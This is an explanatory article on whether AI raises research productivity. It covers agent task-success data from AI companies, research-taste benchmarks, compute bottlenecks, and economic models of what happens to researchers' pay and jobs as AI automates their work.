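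Faster progress in AI helps people with very little condensed knowledge use more of it, and relieves the overload for people with too much. But researchers with slightly less knowledge than the most productive amount fall into what Mi and colleagues call the AI trap. They could still use more knowledge, yet faster progress in AI gives them less and makes their work less productive. Mi and colleagues give the example of a pattern of grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways and later used on highways to reduce accidents. An AI tool built for road engineers might have discarded the runway research as irrelevant.

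Long-run growth still rises in the trap, because in this model knowledge can grow only as fast as AI gets better at condensing it. Since each researcher finds less, sustaining that growth takes a larger share of the workforce. Research would then absorb more people because AI had made them less productive, which makes it a poor buffer for displaced workers. Research employment also rises outside the trap unless condensed knowledge is very scarce. The model's weakest assumption is that only people can have new ideas, which is already hard to reconcile with systems like GNoME that propose new materials. Mi and colleagues do not test the model on data, so it is unclear whether any real field is in the trap.

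Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) raise a similar worry, based on competition, in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Firms in their model innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but brings a bigger advance, and AI helps most with distant ones. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until a rival replaces its product. AI helps rivals too, and a distant discovery gives them more to build on, so the discovery may bring more profit per year but for fewer years. Once the loss from those fewer years outweighs the higher yearly profit, firms turn to safer combinations of nearby ideas.

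In the main simulation, firms pursue increasingly distant ideas until AI does about 80 percent of research tasks, then turn to closer ones. Even then, knowledge growth keeps accelerating because small discoveries arrive more often. In an alternative simulation, where distant discoveries open up more opportunities and new firms enter more easily, firms start turning to closer ideas when AI does about 25 percent of the tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 percent.

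The result depends on the assumption that a distant discovery gives rivals more opportunities than a nearby one. Otherwise, more automation would always push firms towards distant ideas. The percentages come from illustrative parameters, not estimates, so they are a poor guide to when a real industry would change direction. In two papers by Joshua Gans that Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, the order is reversed, with weaker AI encouraging safe, incremental research and only very capable AI encouraging novelty. Even then, growth can slow because scattered discoveries leave large gaps in what people know.

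Early evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows the range of research. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 by Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect on their output. In a study of AlphaFold2, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found the opposite of narrowing, with basic research increasing on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structure was already known.

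### Has AI raised measured research productivity?

AI's effects have appeared in counts of research output, such as papers per scientist, but γ is not based on those counts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* raises the question of whether the indicators that rise with AI use capture the value of research to society. Tripling the number of papers would not raise research productivity if the total number of usable ideas stayed the same.

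Growth statistics are unlikely to settle the question soon. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth by speeding up discovery, and ordinary year-to-year swings would hide a change that small.

A larger rise could also mislead. In the same scenario, AI raises TFP by about 2.9 percent by 2030 by doing existing work more cheaply, and by about 0.1 percent through new ideas. Dividing TFP growth by research input would then show a jump in measured research productivity. The people who invented the AI would deserve some of the credit, but the jump would not mean that ideas had become easier to find.

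Spending on compute could distort the measure in the other direction. Suppose a field triples its budget, spends all the extra money on compute and makes progress twice as fast. Dividing spending by skilled wages counts the compute as extra researchers, so measured research productivity falls by a third, although progress per person has doubled. The method was a reasonable approximation while most of the money paid for people, but it becomes less reliable as AI changes how research works.

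The most useful new evidence would be updated time series for chips, crops and drugs that count people, compute and other equipment separately. If progress from a given mix of inputs kept falling at its old rate, AI would be adding research input without making the remaining ideas easier to find. If the decline slowed, AI would be changing φ, and both displaced workers and further AI would add more than the current γ implies.

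For AI software, researchers would need to compare periods when compute for experiments grew much faster than research staff with periods when it did not. The comparison would show whether r stays above 1 when the amount of thinking grows a lot but the number of experiments does not.

To test the worry that AI narrows research, economists would have to follow discoveries made with and without AI for years and see how often people in distant fields used them.

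## How much of research AI can do now

γ seems to be low for the whole economy, so faster growth needs a very large increase in research input. AI can supply it by taking over nearly all research tasks, or many of them if the remaining tasks don't hold back progress. The best measurements of late 2026 come from AI companies, which use the strongest models and keep detailed records of their researchers' work, but are evaluating their own products. Nearly all of their experiments run on computers, so they are probably further ahead in using AI for research than most other employers of researchers.

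### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. A second report on the subject, with the same main title, followed in November. In the first, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI dropped the cases with an unclear outcome, and it updated the method for the second report.

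Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users, both measured from August to mid-October.

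OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise in success rates. For example, if agents succeed at 79 percent of easy tasks and 25 percent of hard ones, a researcher who delegates one easy task for every four hard ones sees a success rate of 36 percent. Delegating equal numbers of both raises it to 52 percent with no improvement in the agents. If researchers now delegate harder work, the rise could instead understate how much the agents have improved.

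Agents already do a large volume of work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October they ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At the median, that is $600,000 over 250 working days. If the researcher cost the company the same amount, θ would be 50 percent before counting any compute for experiments. OpenAI's own cost is presumably below its list price, and switching to more expensive models raises the total even if the agents do no more work.

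People still steer much of this work. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, although plans are also much shorter than programs. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model that they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

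### Who leads the work at Anthropic

Anthropic instead looks at who leads each piece of work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its index of how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. The Chinese news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

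By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, weighted by the human time it takes, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

A model that rates its own contribution may overstate it, and the rating measures involvement rather than results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says such evidence describes the inputs to AI research and is hard to use to estimate how much AI speeds that research up. A company could let AI lead a quarter of its work and finish its projects hardly any sooner.

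### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

If AI writes the code, the people who remain mostly decide what to try. Researchers call this skill "taste", and it is the most likely candidate for an essential task that people will still do. Several groups tried to measure it in 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the research taste of AI models on eight new, open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model being tested designs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. The same coding agent does the programming in every run, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. For comparison, 24 human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best attempt on each problem is the human baseline. By the paper's measure,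 a model that reaches the same score with half the experimental compute has twice the taste.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight. The human baseline was also modest, since it was the best of about three people.

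The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn rank models by the quality of their final results, the doubling time holds steady at 14.6 months. Recent models have improved much faster at reaching a good result with little compute than at reaching a better result. The first skill is valuable to a company short of compute, but the second matters more for finding new ideas.

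Jaffe and Sherburn also give the model its problem. The evidence on choosing problems is much less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and compared their picks with those experienced researchers reached through discussion. The study estimates that such researchers agree with one another about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time. Guessing would match them 50 percent of the time, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way.

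Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the scientific literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests score models against human preferences, so a model with good ideas that people had overlooked would also score badly. They do show that AI can't yet replace the researchers who choose the questions, at least if the aim is to choose as those researchers would.

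### From finished tasks to faster research

A research project is a chain of tasks. If a project needed ten in a row and an agent completed each with a probability of 46 percent, it would finish the whole project unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. With 79 percent it would finish about one in eleven. It would need about 93 percent on every task to finish half of them. (This assumes that failures are independent and that the agent can't go back and fix its own mistakes.)

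In practice, people step in when AI fails, so a higher success rate mostly saves time. Suppose that describing a task to the AI and checking the result takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and that the researcher redoes whatever fails. At a success rate of 79 percent, the work then takes 41 percent as long as before. At 46 percent it takes 74 percent as long, and at 25 percent it takes 95 percent as long, at which point using AI is hardly worthwhile.

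Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works out what this implies for the overall speed of research, though he is giving his own view and notes that colleagues disagree. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that they divide their time sensibly. He models code and other work as combining with some elasticity σ, like the tasks in the weak-link models.

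| σ between code and other research work | Code per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time spent coding now | Research output per person, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The last column barely changes. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers soon have all the code they need and move their time elsewhere. They could have produced eight times as much code only if coding became enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If the two replace each other easily, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the same output.

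The same table also gives a lower bound for σ. If σ were zero, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers could at most double their other work. Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast and takes more than 17 percent of researchers' time, which implies that σ between code and the rest is at least 0.5. Benjamin Jones assumes a value of 0.5 for research in general, so this estimate is compatible only with the milder form of the weak-link view.

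The weak point of this estimate is how much value it gives a line of code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same work, the true rise in code would be 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher about 2-fold. Staff may also build things they wouldn't have bothered with before, which help research very little. Kwa's central guess is a 2.5-fold gain per researcher.

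Self-reported gains are higher but less reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median fourfold gain in their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain as valuable as employees working four hours for every one they work now, in meetings as well as coding, and calls such a gain very unlikely. In the METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

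METR tried to measure results instead of effort in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, compute and staffing records, surveys and about 15 interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

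The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The study had no control group. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This would be the most important finding for the weak-link view if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

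Even if the 1.9 figure is accurate, it fits both views. If AI fully took over the 26 percent of work that Claude leads and everyone moved to the remaining 74 percent, research input would rise by a factor of 1.8 under the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5. Supervising the AI would reduce that gain, and faster work on the remaining tasks would increase it. Bottleneck theory would therefore predict an acceleration of about this size for a partly automated laboratory.

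### Whether thinking can replace compute

AI companies need compute to run experiments as well as people or agents to think them up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data and the compute for training and running the agents as other inputs that could run short. If agents supply unlimited thinking, progress depends on whether better thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments.

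Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

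From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. But an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so useful experiments get bigger as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments at close to the scale of each company's largest models, instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more thinking without more experiments achieves nothing.

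The same history can support both answers, depending on whether we measure raw compute or large experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2, because a tenfold change in relative price has led to a hundredfold change in quantity. Now suppose the largest models also become 100 times bigger. Each researcher can then run the same number of large experiments as before, but each costs ten times as much relative to wages. Measured in large experiments, σ is zero, because the price rose tenfold and the quantity per researcher did not change.

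Which version is right depends on whether small experiments predict what will happen in large models, and the data don't show whether they do. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The problem with the first estimate is that adding model size to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Earlier work had less evidence, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a σ of 1 in its main model before testing other values.

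The disagreement matters much more for the future than for the present. The table assumes compute stays fixed while the amount of thinking grows. It weights compute at 0.45 and thinking at 0.55, a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa uses.

| σ between compute and thinking | Research input with 2.8 times the thinking | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
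| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 13 |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 41 |

At the gain per researcher that Kwa estimates, every row but the first gives a figure between 1.6 and 1.9. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore evidence against a σ of zero but does little to distinguish among the other values. With a hundred times as much thinking, though, the rows differ by a factor of 20. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software progress can't explode on a fixed stock of chips unless φ exceeds 1. If φ did exceed 1, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible.

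Two observations from OpenAI suggest that compute is already scarce. Its median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff or 30 percent of its compute to keep the best agents, so losing a given share of compute hurts more than losing the same share of staff. When security rules cut the compute for one class of models by 59 percent within a week in August, researchers almost immediately used most of the freed capacity for other models.

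Better taste eases this scarcity, because a model that needs half as many experiments in effect doubles the company's experimental compute. If the recent trend on TasteVal held for a year and carried over to real research, the effect would be like having 16 times as much compute, while the actual supply roughly triples each year by Kwa's figure. But eight benchmark problems are weak evidence for a gain that large, and the slower trend in final results suggests that much of it would not carry over.

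Research can also get past the ceiling without a high σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. The same chips do more research work, and fewer tasks need people. When σ is below 1, the first effect can raise research input only up to a limit, but the second raises that limit. At σ = 0.5, once the automated work is plentiful, each 1 percent cut in the share of human-only tasks raises research input by about 2 percent. So a bottleneck can slow research permanently only if it remains as AI improves. However, the model covers only the compute for running AI researchers and leaves out experiments.

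### Where experiments are physical

In most sciences, experiments involve cells, patients or a furnace, and AI has reduced the time spent thinking before an experiment far more than the time the experiment itself takes.

Drug development shows most clearly the split between design work, which AI can speed up, and testing, which still takes years. A company chooses a target in the body, designs a molecule that acts on it, tests the molecule in cells and animals, and then runs three rounds of trials in people. Insilico Medicine used AI for the first two steps in developing a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. By early 2021, about 18 months after it began, it had a molecule ready for further testing. Getting that far often takes three years or more. Results from a trial of 71 patients, who took the drug for only 12 weeks, appeared in 2025, with the large late-stage trials still to come.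 Even if the AI had done its part instantly, those results would have come only about a year and a half sooner.

AI could also raise research productivity in medicine by choosing better drugs to test, even if trials take as long as they do now. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the share that succeed, the same spending on trials would yield twice as many drugs. Nobody will know whether AI has raised the success rate until many more AI-designed drugs have finished late-stage trials.

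Materials science now has a surplus of ideas. GNoME produced a long list of predicted materials, and in October 2026 Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* reported that Claude agents had found two candidates for magnetic semiconductors that work at room temperature. Robots can also speed up making and measuring such candidates. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists then re-examined the measurements and argued that none was new, so identifying what the robots had made turned out to be the slow part.

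Chip research falls between software and drug research. Engineers design and simulate chips on computers, where agents can help as they do with other code, but a factory then takes months to make them. If a mistake shows up only in the finished chip, the factory needs months more to make a corrected one.

### How a weak link would show up

The best way to tell whether the remaining human tasks hold research back would be to look at how researchers spend their time. High success rates on tasks can't show this. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other research work is 0.5, the share of researchers' time spent coding should have fallen from half to about a sixth, and it should keep falling as agents improve. If σ is 1, the share should not have changed. Anthropic could check this from its own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports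 that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, which fits the weak-link view.

Another test is how long it takes to turn an idea into a working improvement in a finished model. If agents' success on single tasks doubles again and that time hardly shrinks, something else is limiting progress, possibly a shortage of people or chips.

If OpenAI repeated its survey question every few months, the answers could help show whether people or compute is the bottleneck. Teams should become less willing over time to give up colleagues in exchange for agents if the bottleneck is people, and more willing to do so, while holding on to their chips, if it is compute.

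A randomised trial would be even more convincing. A company could give some teams more agents, others more staff and others more compute, and compare how much each group's projects improved over a few months. METR could no longer run an ordinary trial of AI tools because developers were unwilling to work without them. Every team in this trial would keep its agents, which would avoid that problem.

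## What happens to researchers' jobs and pay

At AI companies, people still choose most of the research questions and step in when agents fail. While that lasts, better AI can make researchers' time much more valuable, and their pay can rise steeply. Economists disagree about what happens once AI can do all of researchers' tasks.

### When compute can do the last task

AI can raise researchers' pay while it does only part of their work. In an invented example, a biologist earns $500 a day for reading papers, analysing data and choosing the next experiment. AI learns to read and analyse first, so she spends the whole day choosing experiments. Her laboratory gets far more analysis for its money but still needs her to choose every experiment. Rival laboratories compete for people like her, and her pay rises to $2,000 a day. Restrepo argues that once AI can do all of a researcher's work, the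 researcher's pay falls to the cost of the compute needed to do it.

Then AI learns to choose experiments as well as she does, and can make as many choices as she does in a day using $400 of compute. No laboratory will now pay her more than $400 a day. Her pay stays close to that, though, because a laboratory that could hire her for $300 would save $100 by using her instead of compute, and competition for her would push her pay back up.

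The sum is invented but plausible. Based on OpenAI's figures for October, eight hours of an agent's work uses very roughly $400 of AI, although an agent may get much more or much less done in that time than a person.

As a formula,

pay = price of a unit of compute × units of compute that could do the person's work

A researcher with several skills does best to work on the task that AI would need the most compute to do. Suppose the compute to replace a biologist for a day would cost $20 for reading, $100 for analysis, and more than either for choosing experiments. The biologist then does best to keep choosing experiments.

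More efficient AI software doesn't necessarily lower the researcher's pay. If AI came to need half as much compute for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so the compute needed to do her day's work would still cost $400. If only the choice of experiments came to need half as much, her pay would fall to about $200. AI that improves faster at computer-based research than at other work is therefore a greater threat to these researchers' pay than cheaper AI in general.

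Moving to a job that AI has not taken over wouldn't help researchers much. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. In his account, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, which probably includes science. People may keep some supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or live performance. But firms would automate any such job if it paid more than the cost of the compute needed to do it, so wages stay below that cost.

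Some buyers might still insist on human work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference for human-made goods could in theory keep labour's share of income high, because machine-made goods would become plentiful while people's time stayed scarce. The essay concludes that this probably won't happen, partly because human-made entertainment would have to compete for people's time with much better alternatives. Even if it did, researchers would benefit little, because patients want a drug that works, whoever discovered it.

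### Rising pay and a vanishing share

Pay can grow again once AI does science too. In Restrepo's model, with A as the stock of ideas and v as a constant,

output = A × v × (compute in production + compute that could replace the production workers)

In a competitive market, a worker's pay equals the output that one more worker adds, which is A × v × the compute that could replace that worker. In the long run, the compute needed to replace a worker stays fixed, so pay grows at the same rate as the stock of ideas. Scientists have separate skills in this model, but their pay follows the same rule if laboratories and factories buy compute in the same market.

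The table follows the biologist from the day AI can do everything. It assumes that workers receive 10 percent of all income on that day, and that compute again grows by 30 percent a year and ideas by 10.5 percent.

| Years since AI could do everything | Biologist's pay per day | Workers' share of income | Output, if 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | $1,140 | 0.6% | 52 |
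| 20 | $3,270 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |

The researcher's pay doubles about every seven years and passes its old peak of $2,000 after about 15 years, while the owners of compute receive nearly all income. Her pay rises because of ideas that machines find, so high and rising pay for researchers would not prove that research can still absorb displaced workers.

### Whether wages can fall below their level before AI

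Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If 1 percent of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce output worth 1 percent of the old total wages, because in his model people once produced everything. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers used to add, which in a competitive market equals their present wages. If their old wages were higher than their present ones, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges work to maximize output, so present wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

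The proof sets a floor only for total wages, so biologists can lose if nurses gain more. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. If production needs land or energy as well, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them and may be unable to afford them. The floor then applies only to the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of these resources, and he points out that people own land just as they own their labour, though a researcher who owns no land would get no income from it.

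Ordinary machines create the same difficulty. Workers in Restrepo's starting economy have no machines, but real workers owe much of their pay to the equipment they use. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, include machines from the start and find that wages can collapse. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity and people do the rest. People earn more than machines as long as there are more machines per automated task than people per remaining task. As automation spreads, the same machines cover more tasks while people crowd into fewer.

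The table uses their formula and values, including a σ of 0.5, and keeps the number of machines fixed. The baseline of 100 is the row where machines do 61 percent of tasks, which is today's share in their model.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Earnings per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 36 | 0 |
| 61% (today) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 188 |
| 75% | 127 | 65 | 244 |
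| 80% | 131 | 44 | 296 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 313 |

Output rises by almost a third while wages fall by almost two-thirds. Both economists' results hold here, because wages never drop below the 36 that people would earn without machines. But few people today would accept the wage without machines as a fair comparison. A zone that recreated today's economy would need today's machines, which would each cost three times as much to rent.

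High earnings per machine encourage people to build more machines, which raises wages again. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. With the same values, if machines take over up to 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow in the long run at twice that rate. Above 9 percent, wages grow more slowly, and above 18 percent they collapse. Jones and Tonetti put the rate in American private business since 1950 at about 1.7 percent, so AI would have to speed up automation about tenfold to cause a collapse in this way.

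Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only what a machine earns, no matter how much people have invested. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones, and wages recover from about the ninth year. If scarce minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even when automation goes no faster than in the past.

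Automated research has the opposite effect on wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines help find ideas, every machine and worker becomes more productive, and wages grow along with output even after they have collapsed. So the people who lose most from automated production have the most to gain from automated research, though through higher pay rather than research jobs.

Trammell and Korinek identify conditions under which wages rise, stagnate or fall:

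- If people and machines are the only inputs and machines are not perfect replacements for people, wages rise with output, because a vast number of machines still makes human work a little more valuable.
- If machines are perfect replacements, adding more of them leaves wages where they are.
- If a resource such as land is also scarce and progress improves only machines, wages fall towards zero when machines are perfect replacements. With resources earning 5 percent of income, wages would still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines stayed below 20, which is a very high value.

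They also show how better robots can leave workers with less equipment. Investors can buy equipment for people to use or robots that work alone. When robots become more efficient, investors move money into them until both earn the same return. If equipment earns a third of the income from the work people do with it, a fourfold rise in the robots' efficiency halves wages. In that case, wages rise only if people's productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots'.

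These models thus reach different conclusions from Restrepo's because they make different assumptions about what people need besides their own skill. If people need machines or land that AI can put to better use, wages can fall. Something similar could happen in a laboratory if AI agents propose far more experiments than its chips can run. The return on chips would then rise and the pay for thinking would fall, whether people or AI do it.

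### Sudden and gradual falls in pay

Whether the biologist's pay drops overnight depends on what limits automation. If compute is plentiful and the only limit is AI's abilities, laboratories hand over the choice of experiments as soon as AI can do it, and her pay drops at once from $2,000 to $400. Total wages can jump up or down when this happens. Researchers in other fields may keep their high pay for years, until AI learns the last of their tasks, so a large pay premium doesn't mean a job is safe.

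If compute is scarce, AI may be able to do a researcher's work long before it is worth using. Suppose AI needs $3,000 of compute to do a day of her work choosing experiments, while she earns $800 a day. As the supply of compute grows, the cost of using AI falls and her pay rises until both reach, say, $1,200. After that, her pay falls with the cost of compute towards $400. Restrepo shows that when compute is scarce, AI takes over people's tasks one at a time, starting with those that need the least compute, and total wages rise throughout.

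OpenAI's researchers behave as if compute were scarce, since they would rather lose a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their chips. But running an agent for eight hours already costs less than a researcher's daily salary, so agents probably aren't doing the remaining tasks because they lack the ability. This suggests that researchers' pay will fall suddenly once agents can do those tasks. Korinek and Suh note that such a loss is largest for people with the most training, because automation makes all of it worthless at once. A displaced worker who spent five years on a doctorate could see it lose its value soon after finishing.

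### What the labour market shows so far

Official counts of research staff take a year or more to appear, so evidence on scientists' jobs in 2026 is limited. Haddow (2026), in a sponsored article about the defence industry, *Defense primes advertising one research-scientist role for every 1.4 developer roles*, reports that companies are advertising more jobs for research scientists as their demand for software developers falls. However, an advertisement doesn't always lead to a hire. In a press release from SThree, a recruitment company, *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"*, 45 percent of scientific and technical staff said their employer had struggled to replace specialists who left. A recruiter has an interest in such a finding, but the finding fits the view that few outsiders can do these jobs.

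The best-known figures on AI researchers' pay cover only a few stars, so they show little about what ordinary researchers earn. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was speaking about a competitor. The models predict such high pay for people who do a scarce and essential task, even if AI is about to learn that task.

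American government science has lost staff for reasons unrelated to AI. *More Than 10,000 Federal Scientists Left the U.S. Government in 2025* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that 10,109 scientists and technical experts with doctorates left between January and November 2025, and that the 14 main research agencies had a net loss of more than 4,000. *How Trump Is Dismantling America's Scientific Research Machine* (Flavelle, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has lost more than 1,000 scientists and technical staff, and links losses at the military's laboratories to the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce. On the narrow count of researchers, 4,000 is less than 0.2 percent of the American total, but anyone measuring AI's effect in public laboratories would still have to subtract the effect of these cuts first.

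Much better data exist on young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly pay records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to their peers in less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work instead of helping with it, and employers cut jobs more than pay.

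If research follows the same pattern, AI would first eliminate assistants' jobs and leave those of senior scientists. Assistants' jobs are the usual way into research, so displaced workers would lose that route when they needed it.

The cause of the decline is in dispute. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reviewed the evidence and judged it inconclusive. One study it covers, by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and attributed the fall to rising interest rates. Exposed occupations may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Company statements are a poor guide, since a chief executive would rather blame AI for layoffs than admit to overhiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* makes comparisons within firms, which addresses some of these objections because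 higher interest rates affect a whole firm. It can't rule out that a firm short of money stops hiring beginners in some occupations sooner than in others.

Newer studies have not settled the matter. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a large government survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. But a graduate who takes a job in a café doesn't count as unemployed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

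*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse of the Stanford pattern. It measured how much people in 321 occupations used Anthropic's Claude. Where use was high, it reports a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable loss of jobs. The two studies' job results may be compatible. If one worker in ten is under 26 and employment in that group falls by 16 percent, the whole occupation shrinks by only 1.6 percent, which is hard to detect. The pay results are harder to reconcile, because losing low-paid beginners should raise average pay. Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on top earners, a group that includes many researchers.

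### Research teams may grow before they shrink

The one careful study of research itself, Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* (2026), models a laboratory in which a leader supplies judgment and members carry out the work. AI makes the work cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it, but each piece needs fewer people. Team size therefore rises at most once and falls at most once.

The table uses Fourie's benchmark values. AI costs a tenth as much per task as a team member, and 1 percent more work raises the laboratory's output by 0.6 percent. AI could eventually do all of the members' tasks.

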